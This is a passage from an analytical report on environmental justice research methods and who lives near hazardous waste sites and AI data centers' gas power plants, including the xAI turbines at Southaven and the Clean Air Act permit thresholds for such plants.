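The county is the same in both rows. The tract method counts people who live several miles from the facility as its neighbors and puts most people living within a mile of it in the comparison group.

Facilities often stand near tract edges. The environmental researchers Paul Mohai and Robin Saha measured how often in 2006, and they summarize the results in *Which came first, people or pollution?* (2015). Tracts that contained a commercial hazardous waste facility ranged from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles. About 71 percent of the facilities were within half a mile of a tract boundary, and 49 percent were within a quarter mile. When Mohai and Saha compared tracts with and without facilities, they found no significant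 link with race, much as Anderton's team had. But tracts within one mile or three miles of a facility had significantly higher shares of Black and Hispanic residents than tracts farther away.

Banzhaf and colleagues compared toxic emissions from large US factories in 2000 with the race of nearby residents. They found no positive link between emissions and a census tract's Black or Hispanic share when they counted only factories inside the tract, but they did find one when they counted every factory within 3 km of its center. They also cite a survey of 110 studies in which most of those that found no disparity had used larger areas. Large areas can hide a disparity because they average over the neighborhoods inside them. For example, if minority and white neighborhoods alternated like the squares of a chessboard and every facility were in a minority neighborhood, a map of larger blocks would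 show no pattern.

Circles have weaknesses too. The calculation above assumes that people are spread evenly within each tract, which is rarely true. Using a circle also assumes that everyone inside it is equally exposed, regardless of wind direction or what the facility releases. Been preferred tracts to smaller units because the Census Bureau designs them to be stable and fairly uniform, and because waste sites can reduce home prices several miles away. When a site was on a tract border, she combined the tracts on both sides, which removes much of the error in the invented map.

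The right distance for estimating exposure to a gas plant's pollution depends on the pollutant. A circle a few kilometers wide approximates exposure to nitrogen dioxide fairly well but would miss most of the harm from nitrate particles. Researchers can now measure some pollution directly, as the satellite teams did at Southaven. *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice* (Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2024) credits advances in data and methods over the past decade with making new study designs possible. Better exposure data can show who breathes the exhaust, but researchers still need the facility's history to explain why it is there.

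### Whether the residents or the facility came first

None of the comparisons above can rule out that a facility opened in a white, middle-class neighborhood that later changed. A landfill makes nearby homes less attractive and cheaper. Residents who can afford to leave do so, and people with less money, or people whom landlords and lenders shut out of other neighborhoods, move in. Lawyers and economists call this "coming to the nuisance." Between 17 and 20 percent of US households moved each year in the 1970s and 1980s, so a neighborhood could change a good deal within a decade.

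Vicki Been tested whether Black residents had "come to the nuisance" by looking up the census nearest to each siting decision for the four landfills GAO had studied. All four communities were already disproportionately Black, with shares 1.6 to 3.3 times those of their states. The Black share then fell in all four, by about a third in the two South Carolina communities, whereas coming to the nuisance predicts a rise.

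Vicki Been reworked the sociologist Robert Bullard's study of Houston, which had found that 21 of the city's 25 landfills and incinerators were in mostly Black neighborhoods. She removed duplicate entries and old municipal sites that had closed by the 1970s, which left ten. Half of these had opened in tracts with a higher Black share than the city, which was about a quarter Black. This suggests some disproportionate siting, but far less than Bullard's count did. By 1990 all of the neighborhoods with landfills were disproportionately Black, and most had become poorer relative to the surrounding county.

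Houston may have differed from the counties GAO studied because its residents moved more often. Only 45 percent of them lived in the same home in 1990 as in 1985, compared with 50 to 69 percent in the GAO counties. The rural landfills were also large employers, and their workers may have displaced earlier residents. Vicki Been considered both samples too small to settle the matter.

In 1997 Vicki Been and Francis Gupta published a much larger study of 544 communities with commercial hazardous waste facilities. For facilities that opened between 1970 and 1990, they found no substantial evidence that companies had favored Black or low-income areas, but they did find evidence that companies had favored Hispanic areas. They used census tracts, so the boundary problem applies to their results as well.

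In 2015, Mohai and Saha combined the two improvements, distance and historical census data. They drew a 3 km circle around each of 319 commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. Where a circle covered only part of a census tract, they counted the tract's residents in proportion to the area covered. They compared the people inside the circles with everyone outside them, using the census closest to each facility's opening date, and then tracked the neighborhoods before and after the facilities opened.

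At the time of siting, the white share of the population was lower inside the circles than outside in every period. Repeating the analysis by tract made the disparities nearly vanish. The choice of method therefore probably explains why earlier studies disagreed. Three national studies that followed neighborhoods over time, including Been and Gupta's, did not measure by distance and found little evidence of disproportionate siting, while three studies of single states or metropolitan areas that measured by distance did find it.

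The neighborhoods kept changing after the facilities opened. White residents left, Hispanic and Asian residents arrived, and the number of Black residents changed little. These changes had usually begun a decade or two before the facility opened, so the facility could not have started them. It may still have sped some of them up, since white residents left faster after 1980 around facilities that opened from 1976 to 1980.

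Mohai and Saha also tested whether race still predicted siting after accounting for property values, education and occupation. For each period, they estimated the odds that a tract would be near a new facility. The table gives the direction of each statistically significant result.

| Facilities opened | Number | Black share | Hispanic share | Asian share | Property values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
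| 1966–1970 | 26 | Less likely | More likely | Not tested | No clear effect |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | Less likely | No clear effect | Not tested | No clear effect |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | More likely | More likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | More likely | More likely | No clear effect | Less likely |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | No clear effect | More likely | More likely | Less likely |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | More likely | Less likely |

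"More likely" means tracts with a higher share of that group were more likely to get a facility nearby. In the last column, "less likely" means tracts with higher property values were less likely to get one.

Mohai and Saha conclude that race predicted where facilities were sited better than the socioeconomic measures did. This describes the late 1970s and 1980s fairly well. In the early 1980s, an all-Black tract had nearly seven times the odds of getting a facility as a tract with no Black residents but the same property values, education and occupations. The conclusion is less secure for the whole thirty years, because the Black share of the population had an independent effect in the expected direction in only two of the six periods, and from 1971 to 1975 no racial group's share did.

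The results may also be biased because the sample contains only facilities that were still operating in 1999. The economist James Hamilton found that in 1987, facilities in counties with larger minority populations were less likely to plan cuts in capacity. If those facilities were also less likely to close, the sample would overstate how often companies had chosen minority areas. The regressions also count every tract near a facility as a separate case, even though all of them reflect one siting decision, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

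### Why facilities end up where they do

Companies may build in poor neighborhoods because they want cheap land near a highway or railroad, without considering who lives there. The best support is a 2009 study by the economist Ann Wolverton, which treated location as the firm's decision. According to Banzhaf and colleagues, she found that land, labor and transport explained the pattern better than the neighbors' race or income did. Mohai and Saha found that property values had no clear effect before 1981. These findings may not conflict, since Wolverton studied factories, which need workers and freight links more than waste landfills do.

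Even where economic factors fully explain the pattern, those factors may themselves reflect earlier discrimination. Cities often ran highways and railroads through Black neighborhoods, and zoning boards placed industry there. A study that controls for highway access can then find no effect of race, although race helped determine where the highway went. Banzhaf and colleagues argue that such controls help identify the cause of an inequity but cannot make the inequity disappear.

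In economic models of where people live, households weigh clean air against rent and other needs. Poorer households accept more pollution because they need the money more urgently for other things. If moves to cheaper, more polluted areas caused all of the unequal exposure to pollution, the fair distribution produced by a perfectly fair siting process would not last, and the remedy would have to address income and housing discrimination.

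Studies disagree on whether people move to areas that are already polluted. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, a study of seven sites in the federal cleanup program for toxic waste, found little sign of people moving to the polluted areas between 1970 and 2000. Other studies have found such moves, which are hard to detect because a cleanup can raise rents and bring in wealthier residents, while a bad reputation can outlast the pollution and keep people away. One study that modeled individual decisions found that minority residents were less likely to move away from pollution, largely because they had lower incomes.

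The crudest version of the discrimination explanation is that companies or officials want to harm minority residents or protect white ones. Banzhaf and colleagues call this version a red herring because few activists believe it. Activists more often point to discrimination in housing and zoning, and to government agencies that give some communities less protection.

Studies of enforcement also test whether agencies protect minority communities less. A 1992 study by Lavelle and Coyle found that polluters in minority areas paid lower penalties and that cleanups there took longer. Later studies that controlled for more factors generally found no independent effect of race on inspections or penalties, and one found that the government set stricter cleanup targets in areas with more minority residents. Studies repeatedly found that a community's ability to organize did matter.

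Under the "path of least resistance" explanation, developers and officials choose sites where they expect the least opposition. Poor and minority communities tend to have fewer lawyers, less influence at city hall and less time for hearings. So a company trying to avoid a fight would end up in their neighborhoods even if it didn't care about race.

The most direct evidence is a report that a California state agency commissioned from the consulting firm Cerrell Associates in 1984. It described the communities least likely to protest a waste site as those whose residents had low incomes and no college education, were Catholic, and did not belong to voluntary associations. The report does not prove that companies used this profile.

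A later California case seems to fit the profile. In 1988 a company proposed a toxic waste incinerator at a dump near Kettleman City, where 90 percent of residents were Hispanic and 40 percent spoke no English. Officials gave poor public notice, provided translators only reluctantly and held meetings in hard-to-reach places. Kings County approved the project at first. The county stood to receive $7 million a year, which would have been spread over its 1,400 square miles, while the pollution would have stayed near Kettleman City.

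Statistical studies support this too. Banzhaf and colleagues report Hamilton's finding that hazardous waste companies were more likely to expand in communities with lower voter turnout. Mohai and Saha found that areas with more professionals and managers were less likely to receive a facility in four of the six periods they studied. Areas where the population is turning over may also be easier targets, because neighbors know each other less well and local groups have lost their leaders. That could explain why facilities arrived after the demographic changes had begun.

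If companies were avoiding opposition, disparities should have grown once wealthier communities learned to fight waste sites. In a 2005 study of Michigan, Saha and Mohai found little disparity among facilities that opened before 1970. Disparities emerged in the 1970s, grew in the 1980s as toxic waste disasters made national news, and shrank after 1990 but did not disappear. The decline also fits this explanation, because minority communities had organized against waste sites by then, but other changes in the industry could have produced the same pattern. Similar disparities could emerge if local bans push data centers toward places that are less able to pass bans.

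Low resistance also makes a community cheaper to compensate. In theory, a company could pay residents enough that both sides would prefer to have the facility. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that this works only if residents know the risks, can refuse and have someone to bargain for them. A study of natural gas leases around Fort Worth, Texas, suggests that some groups get worse terms when these conditions aren't met. Black homeowners were less likely than white homeowners with similar incomes to have leases with clauses that protected their health and property, and their payments tended to be smaller. Hispanic homeowners did about as well as white ones, except in areas where many households spoke little English.

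### Which claims hold up

The evidence that hazardous waste facilities are now more common in minority neighborhoods is strong. By 2007 more than half of the people living within 3 km of one were people of color, according to the University of Michigan's *Minority, low-income neighborhoods targeted for hazardous waste*. But the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of facility. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) found that fewer than half of a national sample of ordinary municipal landfills had a higher share of minority or low-income residents within a mile than in the rest of the county. We therefore can't assume that findings about waste facilities apply to gas plants.

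Good but not uniform evidence suggests that minority residents already lived nearby when hazardous waste facilities opened. The evidence is strongest for the late 1970s and 1980s, and it depends on measuring residents' distance from the facilities, which is the better method. People moving in and out afterward probably widened the racial gap in some cities, including Houston, but do not seem to have created it nationally.

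It is much less certain that developers or officials chose these neighborhoods because of who lived there. Intent is rarely documented, and land prices, old zoning decisions and expected opposition all tend to steer facilities to the same places. In their published review, Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019) concluded that researchers still did not know how much weight each explanation deserved. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that facilities tend to go where residents have little power to refuse them, and that race and income affect who has that power.

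## Who lives near AI data centers and their power plants

A data center and the plant that powers it can have different neighbors. People beside a data center that runs on grid power live with noise and some diesel exhaust. Turbine exhaust affects people who live near the turbines, which at Colossus 2 are in a different state from the data center. Most national research has mapped data centers rather than their power plants, so it is only indirect evidence of who breathes turbine exhaust.

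### Who lives near the buildings

According to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, including suburbs, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. About 38 percent of Americans already live within five miles of an operating data center, so living that close to one is too common to identify a disadvantaged group.

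*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, by the economists Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), is the broadest national study. It compares census tracts that have past, new or announced data centers with all other U.S. tracts. The table gives the averages.

| Census tracts | Non-Hispanic white | Median income | In poverty | Rural residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
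| With data centers opened 2010–2023 | 50% | $95,216 | 14% | 8% |
| With data centers opened 2024–2025 | 55% | $112,908 | 9% | 22% |
| With data centers planned for 2026–2030 | 60% | $91,608 | 11% | 41% |
| Without data centers | 58% | about $85,700 | 14% | about 22% |

Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues conclude that data centers, unlike many other unwanted facilities, do not systematically go to poorer or less white areas. Their income figures support this in every period, but the racial pattern changes over time. Tracts where data centers opened from 2010 to 2023 were noticeably less white than other tracts. The small gap for 2024 and 2025 could be due to chance, and tracts with planned data centers are slightly whiter than the rest.

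These racial differences are hard to interpret because the comparison group is the whole country. Until 2023, data centers mostly opened in urban areas, where fewer residents are white, so a gap would appear even if developers ignored race. For planned sites, the national comparison probably understates any gap, because rural America is much whiter than the country as a whole. A white share of 60 percent may therefore be low for the places where developers now want to build. Comparing host tracts with others of similar population density would help correct for this.

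The study also uses 2020 census data for every period. These data are a fair guide to who lived near a data center before it opened in 2024 or later, but for one that opened in 2012, they show who lived there eight years afterward. In the period with a clear racial gap, the data therefore can't always show whether the residents or the data center came first.

The averages are less informative about the largest AI sites because each host tract counts equally, whether it contains a small server building or a gigawatt campus with its own turbines. Planned sites are also in tracts about a fifth as densely populated as the average tract without a data center. Sparsely populated tracts tend to be large, which worsens the boundary problem seen in the waste studies.

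Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, studied 550 data centers in federal environmental records, just under a tenth of the US total, and the roughly 4 million people living within a mile of them. These neighborhoods had a higher share of people of color than the national median but were usually not poorer. They also had more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than the national median, and among the residents, people of color lived with the dirtiest air.

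Hampton and Nost point out that their pollution figures cover all sources, so the study does not show how much came from data centers. City neighborhoods tend to be more diverse and more polluted, with or without a data center. The racial differences in pollution were smaller when the researchers compared neighborhoods with their own states instead of the whole country.

The two studies agree more about existing data centers than their headlines suggest. Both find that the population nearby is less white than the country as a whole and no poorer. Neither looks separately at sites that generate their own power.

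### What the state studies add

Studies of single states usually report a worse picture, partly because they tend to compare data center locations with maps of pollution and poor health, while the national studies look at race and income directly.

The Kapor Foundation, a philanthropy focused on equity in technology, published a report in December 2025 on the health effects of data centers in California, announced in *New Report Reveals How California's Growing AI Infrastructure Threatens Environmental and Health Equity*. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*, the report found that data centers are "overwhelmingly sited in marginalized communities" that already have heavy industry, poverty and chronic illness. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* described a similar analysis,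 which laid clusters of data centers over the state's pollution-screening map and found that they coincided with poor public health indicators.

These overlaps are good evidence that data centers add to existing pollution, but weaker evidence of discrimination in siting. Data centers need industrial land, which is often beside highways and warehouses, and the California map scores places partly by pollution, including diesel soot.

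A broader study, by Santa Clara University researchers for the think tank Next 10, covers every known operating and planned data center in California. It found that developers are increasingly proposing larger facilities in socially vulnerable areas with less reliable water, according to Next 10's summary, *Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California*. The overlap was greatest in Imperial County and Sacramento. Santa Clara University's *New Report Studies Data Center Development, Water Availability and Environmental Justice* reports that about 93 percent of data centers in Los Angeles County had no publicly accessible environmental documents, so neighbors there would struggle to learn what a facility emits.

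In Washington State, the environmental justice coalition Front and Centered compared the locations of 81 data centers with the state's map of environmental health disparities, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or higher out of 10. About 40 percent of all tracts score that high, because the map sorts them into ten equal groups. The difference is modest, and with only 81 sites it could be partly due to chance.

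In Texas, Eslami notes, many Houston data centers are next to communities that already have industrial pollution, while the big clusters around Dallas are near homes in suburbs such as Plano and Richardson. He does not count the people living near the data centers in either area.

Press reports about new gas plants more often describe poor or Black communities. In rural Colleton County, South Carolina, residents are fighting a proposed data center complex and the gas plant and pipeline that would power it. The county is 41 percent Black or Latino, and 23 percent of its residents are poor. According to the Center for Health Journalism, the developers went there after failing to place a similar project in a whiter, more affluent area, which fits the "path of least resistance" explanation. *AI's Data Center Boom Keeps Finding Black Communities* (Blackmore, 2026) describes a community in Georgia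 that is contesting a quickly built power plant serving data centers. These cases show that the pattern occurs but not how often, since reporters tend to cover projects that residents oppose. Measuring the frequency would require a census of the people living near all on-site plants, including those nobody has protested.

### Three ways to count Southaven's neighbors

Satellite data make it possible to count the people living under the pollution at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues defined a hotspot as the area where nitrogen dioxide rose between April and September 2026 by at least a threshold amount, set at a little over a fifth of the average level above the site in earlier springs. To locate residents more precisely than the census does, they divided each census block's population among its non-industrial buildings in proportion to their footprints.

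An estimated 116,100 people live in the hotspot, with a 95 percent range of 103,000 to 137,800. Of these, 65.5 percent live in Tennessee, 76 percent are non-Hispanic Black, and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line. About 18,000 are 65 or older. Halving the cutoff used to define the hotspot raises the population to 156,000 and doubling it lowers the population to 81,000, but the Black share stays between 74 and 77 percent and the poverty rate near 27 percent.

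In July 2026, Reuters used a simpler method in *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, examining the population within five miles of the turbines on each side of the state line. The table compares the results, as Stanciuc reported them, with those for the satellite hotspot and the two counties.

| Area counted | Black residents | Below the poverty line |
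|---|---|---|
| DeSoto County, Mississippi (host county) | 33% | 10% |
| Five-mile circle, Mississippi side | 46% | – |
| Hotspot, Mississippi side | 45% | 19% |
| Five-mile circle, Tennessee side | 94% | – |
| Hotspot, Tennessee side | 93% | 31% |
| Whole hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |

The circle and the hotspot produce almost the same result on each side of the line. This is probably because the nitrogen dioxide increase remains large only out to about five miles (8 km), and because most of the increase came in light winds, which do not push exhaust strongly in one direction. A circle would be less accurate for a plant with tall stacks or a steady prevailing wind.

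A study that recorded only the turbines' host county would classify Southaven as a fairly prosperous, mostly non-Black site, because DeSoto County is two-thirds non-Black and has a lower poverty rate than the average US tract. About 88,000 Black residents live in the hotspot, but only about 18,000 of them live in Mississippi, so a count that stopped at the state line would miss about four-fifths of them.

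The makeup of the people exposed would change again farther from the site. Half of the deaths from nitrate particles occur far away, among a much larger population that probably resembles the region as a whole more than it resembles south Memphis. The claim that Black neighborhoods bear most of the burden is therefore well supported for nitrogen dioxide and other local pollution, but it does not automatically extend to the particles that cause most of the estimated deaths.

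Qiang and colleagues also found that pollution increased more in neighborhoods with more Black or poor residents, based on nearly 600 census block groups, which are smaller than tracts. The link disappeared once they accounted for each block group's distance and direction from the turbines. This means that Black neighborhoods got more pollution because they were close to the turbines and mostly to the north. This result doesn't count against the claim of disproportionate siting, because the dispute is over why the turbines were put there.

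The population figures come from the 2020 census, five years before the first turbine arrived. At Southaven, then, the residents were there first.

### An area without a monitor

The two nearest regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitors that have operated recently are 25 km away in Tennessee and 28 km away in Arkansas. Both are outside the hotspot, and the satellites detected no increase above either one, so the monitors would probably have missed the pollution even if both had worked throughout 2026. The only monitor in Mississippi that reported data in 2026 was about 530 km away.

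Satellite scans had shown the increase by May 2026, according to Qiang and colleagues, but regulators do not use such scans to judge whether an area meets the federal limit. The trailers did not need continuous NOx monitoring either, although the permanent plant will. Mississippi's draft plan for keeping DeSoto County within the ozone limit projects emissions through 2036 but omits the temporary fleet.

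### Cumulative burden in South Memphis

Cumulative burden is the combined effect of all the pollution that reaches a community and the illness and poverty that make more pollution harder to bear. Residents and environmental groups have raised this concern most often about Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood near Colossus 1.

More than 90 percent of residents in Boxtown's ZIP code are Black, and the median household income is $36,000, according to E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*. The ZIP code also has more than 17 industrial facilities that release enough toxic pollution that they must report it to the EPA. ProPublica reported that an oil refinery is among the nearby plants and that the county has high asthma rates. Environmental groups put the neighborhood's cancer risk at four times the national average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural Gas Power Grab for Musk AI Data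 Center in Memphis*.

Boxtown and the Southaven hotspot are separate places, though they are often treated as one. Boxtown's main new pollution source was the older data center, Colossus 1, which is next to a TVA plant about 14 km northwest of the Southaven turbines. Chow (2025), in *‘We Are the Last of the Forgotten’*, an investigation for TIME magazine, linked Colossus 1 to surges in pollution in Boxtown. The satellite evidence is less clear. Qiang and colleagues compared autumn 2024 with the previous autumn and found an increase around Colossus 1 about a quarter the size of Southaven's in spring 2026. The confidence interval reached down to zero, and they did not separate out the neighboring TVA plant's contribution. The case for cumulative burden in Boxtown rests mainly on the number of pollution sources there, including Colossus 1.

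People near the Southaven turbines were already in worse health than their counties as a whole. Reuters found that estimated asthma rates were above the county level in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles, and chronic lung disease rates were above it in 24. Tract-level rates like these are usually estimates modeled from health surveys and demographics, not counts of patients. Air quality was also already poor. Earthjustice, which represents the groups suing xAI, reports in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* that the American Lung Association gave DeSoto County failing grades for both ozone and particles in 2026.

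Poor health also affects the damage estimates. The model behind the figure of 4.4 deaths a year applies each county's average death rate to everyone in the county over 30. If the death rate in part of south Memphis were 30 percent above Shelby County's average, the same rise in particle pollution would kill 30 percent more people there than the model estimates.

Regulators tend to review pollution sources one at a time. When Mississippi reviewed the permanent plant at Southaven, it excluded the temporary turbines on the same land.

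### Why polluters gather near state lines

A state that requires pollution controls bears the cost, in higher prices or lost investment, but shares the benefit with every state downwind, so it has less reason to be strict with a plant whose exhaust soon leaves the state. The political scientists Monogan, Konisky and Woods tested this in 2017 and found that large air polluters are more likely than other industrial facilities to be near their state's downwind border. Morehouse and Rubin (2026) studied power plants and found a similar pattern for coal. Wind direction is important in both tests because power plants need cooling water and many state borders are rivers, so plants would cluster near borders anyway, but water alone would not favor the downwind side.

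The outcomes in Southaven fit the theory's predictions. The turbines are 1.6 km from Tennessee, and nitrogen dioxide has increased mainly to their north, in that state. Qiang and colleagues calculated that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on new turbines, used for 30 years, would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost across all states, but less than 30 percent of its cost in Mississippi alone. Mississippi did not require SCR on the trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, though some have it. In Tennessee, the Memphis permit requires SCR on 15 permanent turbines of the same model as the Southaven ones that have it.

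The evidence about decisions is more mixed. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that Shelby County officials had also maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit, even though the exhaust was released inside their own county. Mississippi applied its position to portable turbines in general, with no special rule for the border. Colossus 2 is at the southern edge of Memphis, so turbines placed just south of it would be in Mississippi regardless of the company's view of either state's regulators.

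Much of the harm would still have fallen in other states if the turbines had been moved inland. When Qiang and colleagues modeled the same fleet at other on-site power projects, some of them 125 to 200 km from a state line, at most about 52 percent of the deaths and other damage fell within the host state. In a second air quality model, the share was below 30 percent. A site's distance from the border mostly affects which state's residents breathe the nitrogen dioxide, since nitrate particles cross state lines from almost anywhere.

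### What the evidence shows about motive

Most of the public evidence about why xAI chose its sites concerns Colossus 1. Musk said xAI chose the site for speed, and the building's history fits that explanation. Electrolux built the factory with $20 million in state and local tax incentives, opened it in 2013 and closed it in 2020, according to Urban Renewal Atlas' *xAI, African-American*. The factory was still empty when xAI was looking for a site, and xAI finished Colossus there in 122 days, as NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims* reported.

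A company looking only for a large, empty factory could have chosen South Memphis without considering who lived there. But its options would have been limited to places where earlier officials and companies had put industry, and one such place in Memphis was beside Boxtown.

For Southaven, the main evidence is timing. The first trailers arrived there within weeks of Shelby County's decision, amid local pushback, to permit the turbines at Colossus 1. The company may have gone looking for an easier regulator, but the timing would be the same if Colossus 2 simply needed power that summer and the nearest suitable land was in Mississippi.

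The timing and demographics cannot show that xAI chose these places because their residents were Black, or that it expected less resistance from them. A list of the sites the company considered, with its reasons for rejecting the others, would be better evidence. North Carolina's screening of more than 90 locations gave researchers that kind of record for Warren County, but a private company generally has no duty to publish one.

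## When a power plant needs an air permit

A private company rarely has to explain in public why it chose a site, but it usually needs an air permit before it builds a power plant there. The Clean Air Act's permit requirement applies to stationary sources, which Mississippi's rules define as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits or may emit a regulated pollutant. Vehicles and movable engines count as mobile sources, which manufacturers must instead build to an emission standard.

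Congress created New Source Review, the permit program for new stationary sources, in 1977. Its strictest form applies only to major sources, which are facilities that could emit more than a certain tonnage of a pollutant in a year. Smaller plants usually need a simpler permit from the state or county, and the smallest may need none.

### Potential to emit

Regulators sort plants by their potential to emit, the most a plant could emit in a year under its legal and physical limits. For a gas turbine, this is the emissions per megawatt-hour times the capacity times 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Under EPA's rules, pollution controls or shorter hours lower this figure only if a regulator can enforce them. A permit that caps a turbine at 4,380 hours a year cuts its potential to emit in half, but a company's promise to run it half the time does not.

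The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI allows a worked example. The group counted 27 trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven with a combined capacity of 495 MW and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. (American air permits use short tons of 2,000 pounds, about 0.91 metric tons.) Working backward from that estimate:

- Running 495 MW for 8,760 hours produces about 4.34 million megawatt-hours.
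- 1,700 tons is 3.4 million pounds, so the estimate implies 0.78 pounds (0.36 kg) of NOx per megawatt-hour.
- Dividing 1,700 tons by 27 gives about 63 tons per turbine.

A gas plant of this type becomes a major source at 250 tons. At the average rate, three turbines come to 189 tons and four to 252, so the company passed the threshold with its fourth turbine. The whole group was at nearly seven times the threshold.

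The implied rate is close to stack test results for two similar turbines with water injection at another site, 0.36 and 0.38 kg per megawatt-hour. But 14 of the 27 turbines have SCR. If those emit 0.04 kg per megawatt-hour, the rate Qiang and colleagues use, they account for only about 70 of the 1,700 tons. The other 13 would then average about 125 tons each, and two or three of them together would exceed the threshold. Whether the SCR's reductions count is also a legal question, because no permit required the company to keep it running.

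### Which machines count together

EPA's rules combine the emissions from all equipment that belongs to the same industry, stands on the same or adjacent properties, and is under common control. If each turbine counted separately, a developer could build a plant of any size without reaching 250 tons.

The Southaven trailers easily fit this description. They all generate electricity on one property, and MZX Tech owns the site. Dividing them among several subsidiaries would not change this, because one parent would still control them all. Cases are harder when a contractor runs the power plant or when a campus has two plants some distance apart.

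### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Type of plant or pollutant | Threshold (tons a year) | Main consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Most plants, in an area with clean air | 250 of one pollutant | Best available control technology, air modeling |
| Listed types, including steam power plants, in an area with clean air | 100 of one pollutant | The same |
| Any plant, in an area that fails the ozone standard | 100 of NOx, falling to 10 in the worst areas | Lowest achievable emission rate, offsets |
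| Hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde, anywhere | 10 of one, or 25 in total | A separate set of emission limits |
| Operating permit, in an area with clean air | 100 of one pollutant | One document with every air rule that applies |

The second row has the odd effect of setting a lower threshold for plants that emit less per unit of electricity. Combined-cycle plants generally fall under the 100-ton threshold because they make steam, while simple-cycle plants, which emit more, get the 250-ton one.

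The Southaven fleet also looks like a major source of other pollutants. The NAACP estimated that it could emit about 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year.

An area's official designation determines whether it counts as having clean air, and that designation can lag behind monitor readings. DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, is designated as meeting federal standards, so the 250-ton threshold applies there. But the county's ozone readings have exceeded the federal standard for several years, according to the NAACP. Mississippi's rules partly address this mismatch by requiring new major sources to obtain offsets wherever pollution is above the standard, whatever the designation.

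In a clean-air area, the permitting agency sets limits for a major source based on the best available control technology (BACT). It looks for the largest reduction the particular plant can achieve, after weighing cost, energy use and other environmental effects. Installing good equipment voluntarily is not equivalent, because the emission limit applies whenever the plant runs. The company must also use an air quality model to show that its exhaust won't cause or contribute to a violation of a federal air standard.

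In an area that already fails an air quality standard, the company must instead meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which leaves it far less room to argue that the controls cost too much. It must also obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters that at least make up for what the new plant emits.

Before deciding, the agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments, usually for 30 days. Neighbors can point out errors and argue for tighter limits, but they don't vote on the permit.

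A major source also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Act. This permit collects all the air rules that apply to the plant, along with the monitoring needed to check compliance, but adds few new limits. The operator must certify every year whether the plant has complied.

### Staying just under the threshold

A developer can avoid major source review by accepting enforceable limits, for example on hours or fuel, that keep the plant's potential to emit below the threshold. Lawyers call the result a synthetic minor permit. The practice is common, and Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) quotes federal guidance that describes it as a lawful way to avoid Title V. In August 2026, EPA issued a synthetic minor permit for a power plant in New Mexico. Limiting emissions can also benefit neighbors, but how much depends on whether the limit constrains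 the plant and whether outsiders can check it.

Tucker County, West Virginia, shows how hard that check can be. In March 2025, Fundamental Data applied to build a gas plant, the Ridgeline Facility, between the towns of Thomas and Davis. Its *Air Quality Permit Notice Ridgeline Facility* estimated potential emissions of 99.35 tons of NOx, 97.46 tons of particles and 9.42 tons of all hazardous pollutants combined. The first two figures are just under 100 tons. The third is well below the 25-ton threshold for combined hazardous pollutants, and too low for any single one to reach the 10-ton individual threshold.

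The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Notice of Appeal* (2025) puts the Ridgeline plant's maximum fuel use at more than 5,600 million Btu an hour. That would be enough for roughly 600 MW from simple-cycle turbines. If the plant burned gas at that rate all year, it would have to average about 1.1 parts per million (ppm) of NOx to stay within 99.35 tons of NOx a year. The strict permit for Colossus 1 in Memphis allows 2 ppm. At 2 ppm, Ridgeline could stay within its tonnage only by running at about 55 percent of its full annual output.

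So the plant would have to be either unusually clean or partly idle. The application proposed a cap of 61,320 turbine-hours a year on gas, which equals seven turbines running around the clock. The cap restricts nothing if the plant has seven turbines, but if it has a dozen, several must be off on average, and the 99.35 tons looks achievable with ordinary SCR.

Residents could do little during the public comment period to test the emissions figure that kept the plant out of major source review. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection listed the facility's configuration and technical information among the material that the company had submitted as confidential. The Conservancy objected that the redactions covered information needed to see how the company had calculated its emissions. The redactions don't show that the calculation was wrong, and the state's engineers, who had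 the unredacted version, accepted it.

The process was otherwise fairly open. The state announced the draft on June 18, 2025, and held public meetings on June 30 and July 17, according to its *Final Determination*. It issued the construction permit on August 15, 150 days after the application.

Project Jupiter, a large data center complex planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico, raised the question of what counts as one source. A company named Acoma applied for permits for two gas plants, an east and a west microgrid, with a total of 41 simple-cycle turbines. The Albuquerque Journal reported projected NOx emissions of 248.9 tons a year from one plant and 249.97 from the other, both just below the 250-ton threshold.

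Together, the two plants would emit about 499 tons, twice the threshold. Colin Cox, an attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Journal that dividing the project skirted the state's rules. His case looks strong on the reported facts, because one company filed both applications and both plants would generate electricity and serve the same complex. The main remaining question would be whether the two sites were adjacent.

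The applications were also hard to check. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that large portions of them were redacted and asked for a longer comment period, according to Buffalo's Fire (*NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter*, 2025).

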